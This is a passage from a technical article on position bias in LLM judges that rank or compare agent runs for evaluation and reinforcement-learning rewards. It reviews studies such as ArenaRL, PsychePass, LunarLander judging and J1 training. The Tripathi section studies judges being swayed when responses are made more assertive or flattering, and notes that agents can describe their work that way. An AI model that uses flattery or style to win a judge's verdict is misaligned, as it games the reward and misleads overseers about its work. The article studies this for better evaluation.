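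Discarding pairs whose verdicts flip is riskier when the remaining verdicts become training data. The remaining pairs have large, easily judged differences, so they give a reward model few examples of small ones. The problem may get worse during training. *ArenaRL* points out that an agent's runs become more alike as it improves. Closer pairs flip more often, so discarding would remove a growing share of the data.

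Picking an arbitrary winner for these pairs would make their labels mostly noise. A training method that accepts ties or uses the size of the averaged lead can keep the pairs without treating either run as the clear winner.

### Tournaments of agent runs

*ArenaRL* uses two-order scoring on a large scale. For each task, the agent produces a group of runs, one of them by always choosing its most probable next token. This run serves as the anchor. The method then ranks the group in four steps:

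1. The judge compares every other run with the anchor. For eight runs, this takes seven matches.
2. The scores from these matches give each run a seed, or provisional rank.
3. The runs enter an elimination bracket in which the top seed meets the bottom seed, and so on. This takes another seven matches.
4. The final ranking becomes the reward, from 1 for the best run to 0 for the worst.

The run with the higher total over both orders wins each match, as it would with averages.

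The paper compares five tournament formats on travel planning, with groups of eight runs. After training with the seeded bracket, which took 14 matches, the agent beat a fixed set of reference runs in 32.5% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. A full round-robin, in which every run meets every other, gave 32.9% but took 28 matches. A double-elimination format with random starting positions took 14 matches and gave 30.2%.

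None of these experiments separately tests the effect of swapping the order. The paper also varies the group size and the starting model, but it doesn't compare an agent trained on scores from one order with an agent trained on scores from both. So the results support the tournament as a whole, but they don't show how much the second order contributes.

*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the successor method, keeps the seeded bracket but also asks the judge to identify the steps that decided the match and describe strategies that the agent could reuse. The paper's description of the method doesn't mention judging the trajectories in a second order, so the question remains open.

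The comparison of model calls lists 240 for ArenaRL, covering eight groups of 16 runs. A seeded bracket for 16 runs has 30 matches, so eight groups have 240 matches, or one call per match. Scoring each match in both orders would take 480 calls. Either the comparison used one order, or it counted each two-order match as a single call.

The richer feedback also makes it harder to combine the results from the two orders. A developer can average two scores but has no obvious way to average two lists of decisive steps. If the judge names different winners in the two orders, its explanations will credit different runs. In ArenaFlow, a step that the judge credits can receive up to twice the training signal of an ordinary step in the same run, and later rounds count for more. A slot preference that decides the final could therefore reward the wrong run and strengthen the wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues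 had three experts check the judge's choice of steps in 200 comparisons and found fairly good agreement, but this doesn't test whether the choice depends on order.

### One order against two

The closest test of the swap's value uses written solutions to mathematics problems. In *Joint Consistency*, Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026) collected solution traces from many models and used a judge to choose the final answer. The judge scores each trace alone and compares traces in pairs, and their method combines the two kinds of score.

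In each comparison, the judge estimates the probability that the first trace is better. Let *u* be its estimate for trace A when A is first, and *v* its estimate for trace B when B is first. The combined preference for A is:

- preference for A = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eᵛ)

If the judge gives 0.9 to whichever trace comes first, the result is 0.5, a tie. If it gives A 0.9 and B only 0.4, the result is 0.62 in favour of A.

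For the one-order test, Yao and colleagues either kept *u* and replaced *v* with 1 − u, or kept *v* and replaced *u* with 1 − v. They used the same traces and judge outputs, so only the use of the second order changed. The table gives accuracy averaged over 12 settings (four competitions with three sample sizes each). The separate figures for the two single orders are calculated from the published results.

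| Comparisons used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both orders | 97.1% |
| Forward order only | 96.1% |
| Reverse order only | 97.6% |
| Mean of the two single orders | 96.8% |

Using both orders gained 0.22 points over the mean of the two single orders but required twice as many calls. The reverse order alone did better than the combination, beating it in five of the 12 settings and losing in two. The forward order alone never beat the combination. These results probably aren't a reason to prefer the reverse order. Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the 12 settings reuse the same four sets of problems. A developer also couldn't know in advance which order would do better.

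Order may have changed many verdicts even though the gain was small. The test measures the accuracy of the final answer, which depends on many comparisons and on scores that don't involve an order. Most of the problems were also too easy to reveal a difference. Yao and colleagues divided them into six groups by difficulty, and their method was right at least 98.5% of the time in the five easier groups. Someone who uses each verdict separately, for example to label a pair of agent runs for training, can't rely on this result.

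### When totals help and brackets hurt

Errors caused by order can cancel out in the win totals if each agent appears first equally often. Suppose order decides 20 of 100 comparisons between an old and a new agent, and the judge always favours the first slot in those 20. With balanced positions, each agent gains 10 wins and the difference between their totals doesn't change. But a developer who reads the new agent's losses to find out what went wrong will find about 10 that were caused by the order rather than by anything the agent did.

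If a round-robin doesn't balance the order in which runs are shown, it can rank them by their position in the list. For example, if the judge always picks the first slot and the earlier run in the list always goes there, run 1 of eight gets seven wins, run 2 gets six and run 8 gets none. This ranking looks perfectly consistent, and a reward based on it would train the agent on the order of the list. Judging each pair in both orders would turn all 28 pairs into ties.

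An elimination bracket is more fragile than a round-robin because one wrong verdict can eliminate the best run. With eight runs, the best one must win three matches. Suppose the judge is deterministic, order decides 20% of the best run's matches, and it wins the rest. With random positions, it loses half of the matches decided by order, so it wins each match with probability 0.9 and the bracket with probability 0.9³, or 73%. In a round-robin, it can lose one of its seven matches and still finish first.

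Agree-or-tie doesn't solve this problem by itself, because one run still has to advance from a tied match. If a coin toss decides, the best run again wins each match with probability 0.9, so the developer pays for twice as many calls and still has a 73% chance of finding the best run. Averaging scores can do better, because when the winner changes with the order, the size of each run's lead can still separate the two.

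If the higher seed always appears first and the judge favours the first slot, close matches will tend to confirm the seeding, including any mistakes in it.

Yao and colleagues describe a bracket that eliminated the correct trace for a competition problem. The correct answer was 254, but the trace lost in the second round to one that answered 128. Their method, which uses all the comparisons, chose 254. On traces from weaker models, elimination averaged 45.8% accuracy, compared with 50.3% for taking the most common answer.

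But elimination isn't always worse. In the 12 main settings it averaged 95.1%, compared with 94.8% for choosing the most common answer and 85.0% for ranking by wins minus losses over pairs of the most frequent answers. Neither experiment isolates errors caused by order, so they don't show how much swapping the order would improve elimination.

### What the second order costs

Suppose a developer wants to rank eight runs of 30,000 tokens each. Every comparison puts 60,000 tokens from the two runs in the prompt, plus the task, the tool list and the instructions.

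| Format | Matches | Calls in both orders | Input tokens, both orders | Input tokens, one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination bracket | 7 | 14 | 0.84 million | 0.42 million |
| Seeded bracket, as in ArenaRL | 14 | 28 | 1.68 million | 0.84 million |
| Full round-robin | 28 | 56 | 3.36 million | 1.68 million |

The budget for the second order could instead be spent on a different tournament format. With 0.84 million tokens, the developer can run a plain bracket in both orders or a seeded bracket in one. With 1.68 million, the developer can run a seeded bracket in both orders or a full round-robin in one. No published experiment on agent runs seems to compare these options.

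The cost of a single ranking may hardly matter. At the price Yao and colleagues quote for the open model GPT-OSS-120B, $0.039 per million input tokens, the most expensive option costs about 13 cents. But training needs many more rankings. Zhang and colleagues trained their agent for 120 steps with eight groups per step, or 960 tournaments. If each group had eight runs of 30,000 tokens, judging in both orders would take about 0.8 billion input tokens for plain brackets and 3.2 billion for round-robins. Their actual runs were probably much shorter, since their figures for ArenaRL imply about 6,300 tokens per match.

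Some providers charge less when several prompts begin with the same text. In a two-order round-robin, each run appears first in seven prompts, so the judge's provider can reuse its processing of that run in six of them. The lower price would apply to 1.44 million of the 3.36 million tokens. A plain bracket allows less reuse because most runs drop out early.

A developer can also skip the second call when the first lead is large enough. Suppose that in earlier swap tests on similar runs, position never shifted the lead by more than 1.5 points in either direction. If the first call gives B a lead of 3, at least 1.5 points must come from the trajectories themselves, so B would still win after averaging. Only pairs with a first lead of 1.5 or less need the second call.

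This saves calls only if the judge often gives clear leads, and it is safe only while the new runs resemble the tested ones. Longer runs could have larger residuals, so the developer should still judge a random sample of pairs in both orders. The lead from a single call also includes the slot preference, which matters if the developer uses the lead as a reward.

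## Other ways to present or score two runs

Swapping the order of the runs lets a judge's errors cancel afterwards, but doesn't make the judge less biased. A developer can also try to reduce the bias within each verdict by rearranging the runs in the prompt, scoring each run alone, shortening what the judge reads or training the judge. Of these methods, only rearrangement seems to have published before-and-after figures for slot preference on long records, and those records are counselling sessions without tool calls.

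### Alternating the stages

*PsychePass* ranks 12 language models by how well they act as counsellors. Each model holds a 44-turn session with each of 100 simulated clients. DeepSeek-R1 then compares two models' sessions with the same client on 12 qualities, such as empathy and memory. According to the paper, pilot tests showed that swapping the order was not enough to eliminate position bias. *PsychePass* therefore cuts both sessions into stages and alternates them, so the judge reads A's first stage, B's first, B's second, A's second, and so on. It still runs every match twice, swapping the two models.

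The validation experiment counted how often each position won. With alternated stages, the first position belongs to the session that opens the prompt.

| Format, with both orders judged | First position wins | Second position wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions, one after the other | 56.8% | 37.5% | 19.3 points |
| Alternated stages | 47.4% | 46.0% | 1.4 points |

Calling swapping "insufficient" is puzzling, because averaging over both orders removes a slot preference by construction. The experiment counts wins by position, and swapping can't change that count because each prompt is as vulnerable to bias as before. The 19.3-point difference therefore shows that the judge was biased, but not that the combined results were.

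Swapping the order still leaves individual verdicts unreliable. If the remaining 5.7% of verdicts on whole sessions were ties, pairs with one win and one tie can explain at most 5.7 of the 19.3 points, so the first position must have won in both orders in at least 13.6% of comparisons. This matters for *PsychePass* because its verdicts also train a reward model. If both verdicts on such a pair became training labels, they would contradict each other.

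The flipped pairs also push the models' ratings closer together, since each model gets one win. Suppose an unbiased judge would prefer the better of two counsellors 80% of the time, a gap of 241 points on the rating scale in *PsychePass*. If order decides a random fifth of the pairs, the better model wins only 74% of verdicts and the gap shrinks to 182 points. The ranking stays the same, but models with similar ratings become harder to tell apart.

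Alternation nearly eliminated the average preference for a position. Flips in opposite directions could still cancel out in the 1.4-point figure, although *PsychePass* reports that the remaining inconsistencies occurred only between models of similar ability. The paper also doesn't show that the verdicts became more accurate. Two experienced counsellors checked a sample of the results, but verdicts on whole sessions had no similar check.

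Alternating the stages gives the two sessions almost the same average place in the prompt and puts matching stages next to each other. If each session has five stages, the whole-session prompt puts A's stages in places 1 to 5 and B's in places 6 to 10, while alternation puts A's in places 1, 4, 5, 8 and 9. Putting matching stages together could help a judge that has no position preference but struggles to find the corresponding passage. An experiment could separate the two effects by always putting A first within each stage (A1, B1, A2, B2), which keeps matching stages together without balancing which session comes first.

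With five stages, A also comes first in three and B in two, so a preference for whichever session comes first within a stage would only partly cancel out. This is a good reason to keep judging in both orders.

### When the stages don't line up

Alternation suits *PsychePass* because a script controls the simulated client. Turns 1 to 5 are for building trust, turns 6 to 10 are for exploring the client's patterns, and the later phases also start at fixed turns. Stage 3 of one session therefore covers the same part of the script as stage 3 of the other.

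The refund runs would divide just as easily, into order lookup, policy, refund and closing message, but most agent runs would be harder to divide. One coding agent may edit a file at step 5 while another is still searching at step 20, so cutting both runs by step number would put an edit beside a search. Cutting by type of activity is no easier, because agents often edit, test and return to searching several times. A person or a model would have to decide where each stage begins, and the judge would see any bad cut whichever run came first.

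Alternation also separates steps that depend on each other. The 400-dollar refund is wrong because of a policy the agent read one stage earlier, and the judge would see part of the other run between the policy and the refund. In a coding task, the judge would have to track two versions of the same files. The method is more promising for tasks with fixed checkpoints, such as a booking agent that must search, reserve and pay in that order. *PsychePass* tested it only on counselling, so any benefit for tool-using agents is still an assumption.

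### Scoring each run alone

Pointwise scoring rates each run separately, so there is no presentation order to bias the judge. In Plan-RewardBench, pointwise reward models also lost accuracy more slowly than pairwise judges as inputs grew longer. But pointwise scores can still be less accurate at identifying the better run.

In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) compared the two approaches on LunarLander, a simulated task in which a program must land a spacecraft on a pad. The test used 2,046 text descriptions, each covering an attempt from a given moment to its end, including positions, speeds, engine use and the outcome. Two Gemini judges scored each description from 0 to 10, compared descriptions in pairs, and ranked groups of about seven. The simulator's reward determined the correct answers.

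| Judge | Scoring alone | Comparing two | Ranking a group | Pairs with equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 64.3% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 50% |

A tie counts as half right. The scoring and ranking figures cover 6,792 pairs, but the judges compared only 823 of these directly, in both orders. Comparing beat scoring by 8.2 points for Flash-Lite (95% interval 5.3 to 11.2) and 9.9 for Flash (6.2 to 13.6).

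Scoring did badly partly because the judges used so little of the scale, which led to ties. Flash gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, together almost half the total. But ties don't explain the whole gap, because even on the pairs to which Flash gave different scores, its accuracy was about 61% (calculated from the published rates), compared with 66% for ranking.

Comparison helped most when the difference between two attempts was clear. It was then 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring. When the attempts were nearly equal, every format was close to chance. These results don't support the usual argument for comparison, which is that it reveals subtle differences.

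However, the simulator's reward is an imperfect standard. A craft standing still on the pad with its engines firing slightly doesn't get the landing bonus, a rule the judges' instructions didn't mention. Giving two such landings the same score is reasonable but earns a judge only half credit. When one craft crashed and the other didn't, both judges ranked the pair correctly essentially every time.

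Yu reports that the consistency of rankings between two presentation orders was 0.74 for Flash-Lite and 0.87 for Flash. Order therefore mattered even with short descriptions of trajectories, though these figures aren't flip rates for pairs.

### A result in favour of scoring

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, made the opposite recommendation after testing judges on short chatbot responses. They recorded which of two responses a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its facts. Across four open models, the rewritten response won in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judge scored each response alone.

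Tripathi and colleagues had already combined the pairwise results from both orders, so the 35% reflects a bias toward style that swapping the order doesn't remove. They left out GPT judges, partly because those models have a strong position bias and partly because the probabilities needed to combine the two orders in the same way weren't available.

A coarse scale produces fewer reversals, so the 9% alone doesn't prove that scoring is more accurate. A second experiment is more convincing. Judges decided which response followed a set of formatting instructions, and string-based checks determined the right answer. Making the worse response more assertive sharply reduced pairwise accuracy but barely changed accuracy from separate scores. The pairwise drop was larger when the worse response broke only one or two of the three instructions.

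Tripathi and colleagues also tested judges on pairs of responses that followed the instructions equally well. Judges gave tied scores to 85% to 93% of these pairs when scoring each response separately, but declared a tie on only 2% to 7% when comparing the two directly. The tendency to give equal scores, which hurt the LunarLander judges' performance, was therefore correct here. The LunarLander descriptions also consisted mostly of measurements in a fixed format, so tone could do little to favor one attempt.

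Agent runs contain both kinds of material. Tool calls and results resemble the LunarLander measurements, while the agent's messages can be assertive or flattering. I therefore expect scoring to be safer when agents differ mainly in how they describe their work, and comparison to be better when they differ in what they did. Neither study tests this on full transcripts.

A judge that scores each run separately can't compare it with the other. It can still catch the 400-dollar refund, because the run contains both the policy and the amount. But if both agents refund 40 dollars and one asks the customer for the order number twice, each run might get a 9 on its own. A judge that saw the runs together would notice the unnecessary question.

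A compromise is to score every run first and compare only the pairs that tie. With eight runs, comparing all 28 pairs in both orders takes 56 calls. If half the pairs tie, the compromise takes 36 calls: eight to score the runs and 28 to compare the 14 tied pairs in both orders. Order can then affect only the tied pairs, but if the scores rank a pair wrongly, no comparison follows that could correct the mistake.

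### Shortening the runs

The AgentLens judge read reviews as well as the runs. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead shortens the runs. Shorter records bring the decisive steps closer together in the prompt, which might reduce order effects.

They train a coding agent with a reward that depends on whether its patch passes the tests. When several attempts at the same task all fail, the reward can't distinguish them, so the model that produced the attempts also compares them in pairs. Before each comparison, the software prepares a shorter version of both runs:

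- It removes the agent's private reasoning.
- It keeps every tool call with its exact arguments.
- It keeps short tool results and error messages, and cuts the middle out of long file views.
- It has a model summarise any other result that is still too long.

The judge also sees a correct patch and some counts, such as how many commands the agent ran after its last edit. It picks a winner and labels the preference slight, clear or strong.

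In the refund example, these rules would preserve the amounts, 40 and 400. But if the policy were long, a summary might omit the refund limit, leaving the judge no basis for choosing between the amounts in either order. Shortening is safest when it removes material that doesn't affect which run was better, but that requires knowing in advance which material is irrelevant.

Wu and colleagues randomise which run comes first but don't report a swap test, so any reduction in order sensitivity is assumed. They checked the judge against another model, Kimi K2.5, on 200 pairs at regular points during training. Agreement, measured by macro F1 (a balanced score), was generally around 0.6 to 0.7, where random choices would give about 0.5. If both models saw each pair in the same order and favoured the same position, position bias could explain some of that agreement.

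The comparisons were still useful for training. After 270 training steps, a 14-billion-parameter agent trained with them solved 33.2% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 31.0% with the test reward alone and 30.9% with random extra rewards of the same size. This is indirect evidence about order. The runs were presented in random order, so a judge that always picked the same slot would also have produced rewards unrelated to quality. The judge must have been responding to the runs at least some of the time, but the gain doesn't show how often position decided the verdict.

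Wu and colleagues also tried grading each run separately against a rubric, and ranking a whole group of runs at once. Neither method clearly improved the agent in preliminary tests, and they didn't tune either one further. The result for separate grading fits the LunarLander test, though it is much weaker evidence. The result for group ranking doesn't fit that test, where ranking did about as well as direct comparison.

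Random order may be enough for this kind of training. Yu proves that if a judge sometimes picks the first slot regardless of quality, and the order doesn't depend on the agent's actions, the bias adds noise to training without changing its average direction. In a LunarLander simulation, the agent's final score was 262 with clean labels and 250 with position-biased ones. When independent errors made a similar share of labels wrong, about 25%, the score fell to 70. Independent errors did more harm because they also affect easy comparisons and, unlike position bias, weaken the average signal. The labels came from a formula, so the simulation doesn't show that a real judge's bias behaves this way.

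### Training the judge on both orders

The most direct remedy is to train the judge to ignore order. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with reinforcement learning on 22,000 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair constructed to be worse. Both orders of a pair appeared in the same training batch, and the judge received a reward of 1 only if it picked the better response in both orders.

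Under the two-order rule, a judge that always picks the first slot earns nothing, because it is right in only one of the two orders. It would average 0.5 if each verdict were rewarded separately. A judge that guesses independently each time averages 0.25, and only a judge that recognises the better response in both orders can regularly earn more.

The table shows how often three kinds of judge were right in both orders on two sets of short responses. EvalPlanner is an earlier judge trained on the same pairs with a different method.

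| Judge | Size | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, no judge training | 8B | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| EvalPlanner | 8B | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| J1 | 8B | 42.0% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.3, no judge training | 70B | 48.6% | 52.2% |
| EvalPlanner | 70B | 56.6% | 65.4% |
| J1 | 70B | 60.0% | 69.3% |

J1 did better than both alternatives at each size, but this measure combines accuracy with consistency. The larger J1 judge was right in both orders on 60% of JudgeBench pairs. That figure doesn't show how many of the other pairs it got wrong in both orders and how many had a verdict that changed with the order. The gain over EvalPlanner also can't be attributed to the two-order reward alone, because the two judges were trained by different methods.

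Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise version, which scores each response from 0 to 10 and earns a reward when the better response gets the higher score. This reward should discourage the ties that hurt scoring in LunarLander, since equal scores don't identify the better response.

Both versions were trained and tested on single responses, so we can't infer that a judge trained this way would stay consistent with two 30,000-token runs in its prompt. The same reward would work with KC's damaged runs, where the better run is known in advance. A judge trained on those runs would need testing on kinds of damage it hadn't seen in training, because it could learn to spot the edits in either order without learning to judge the work.
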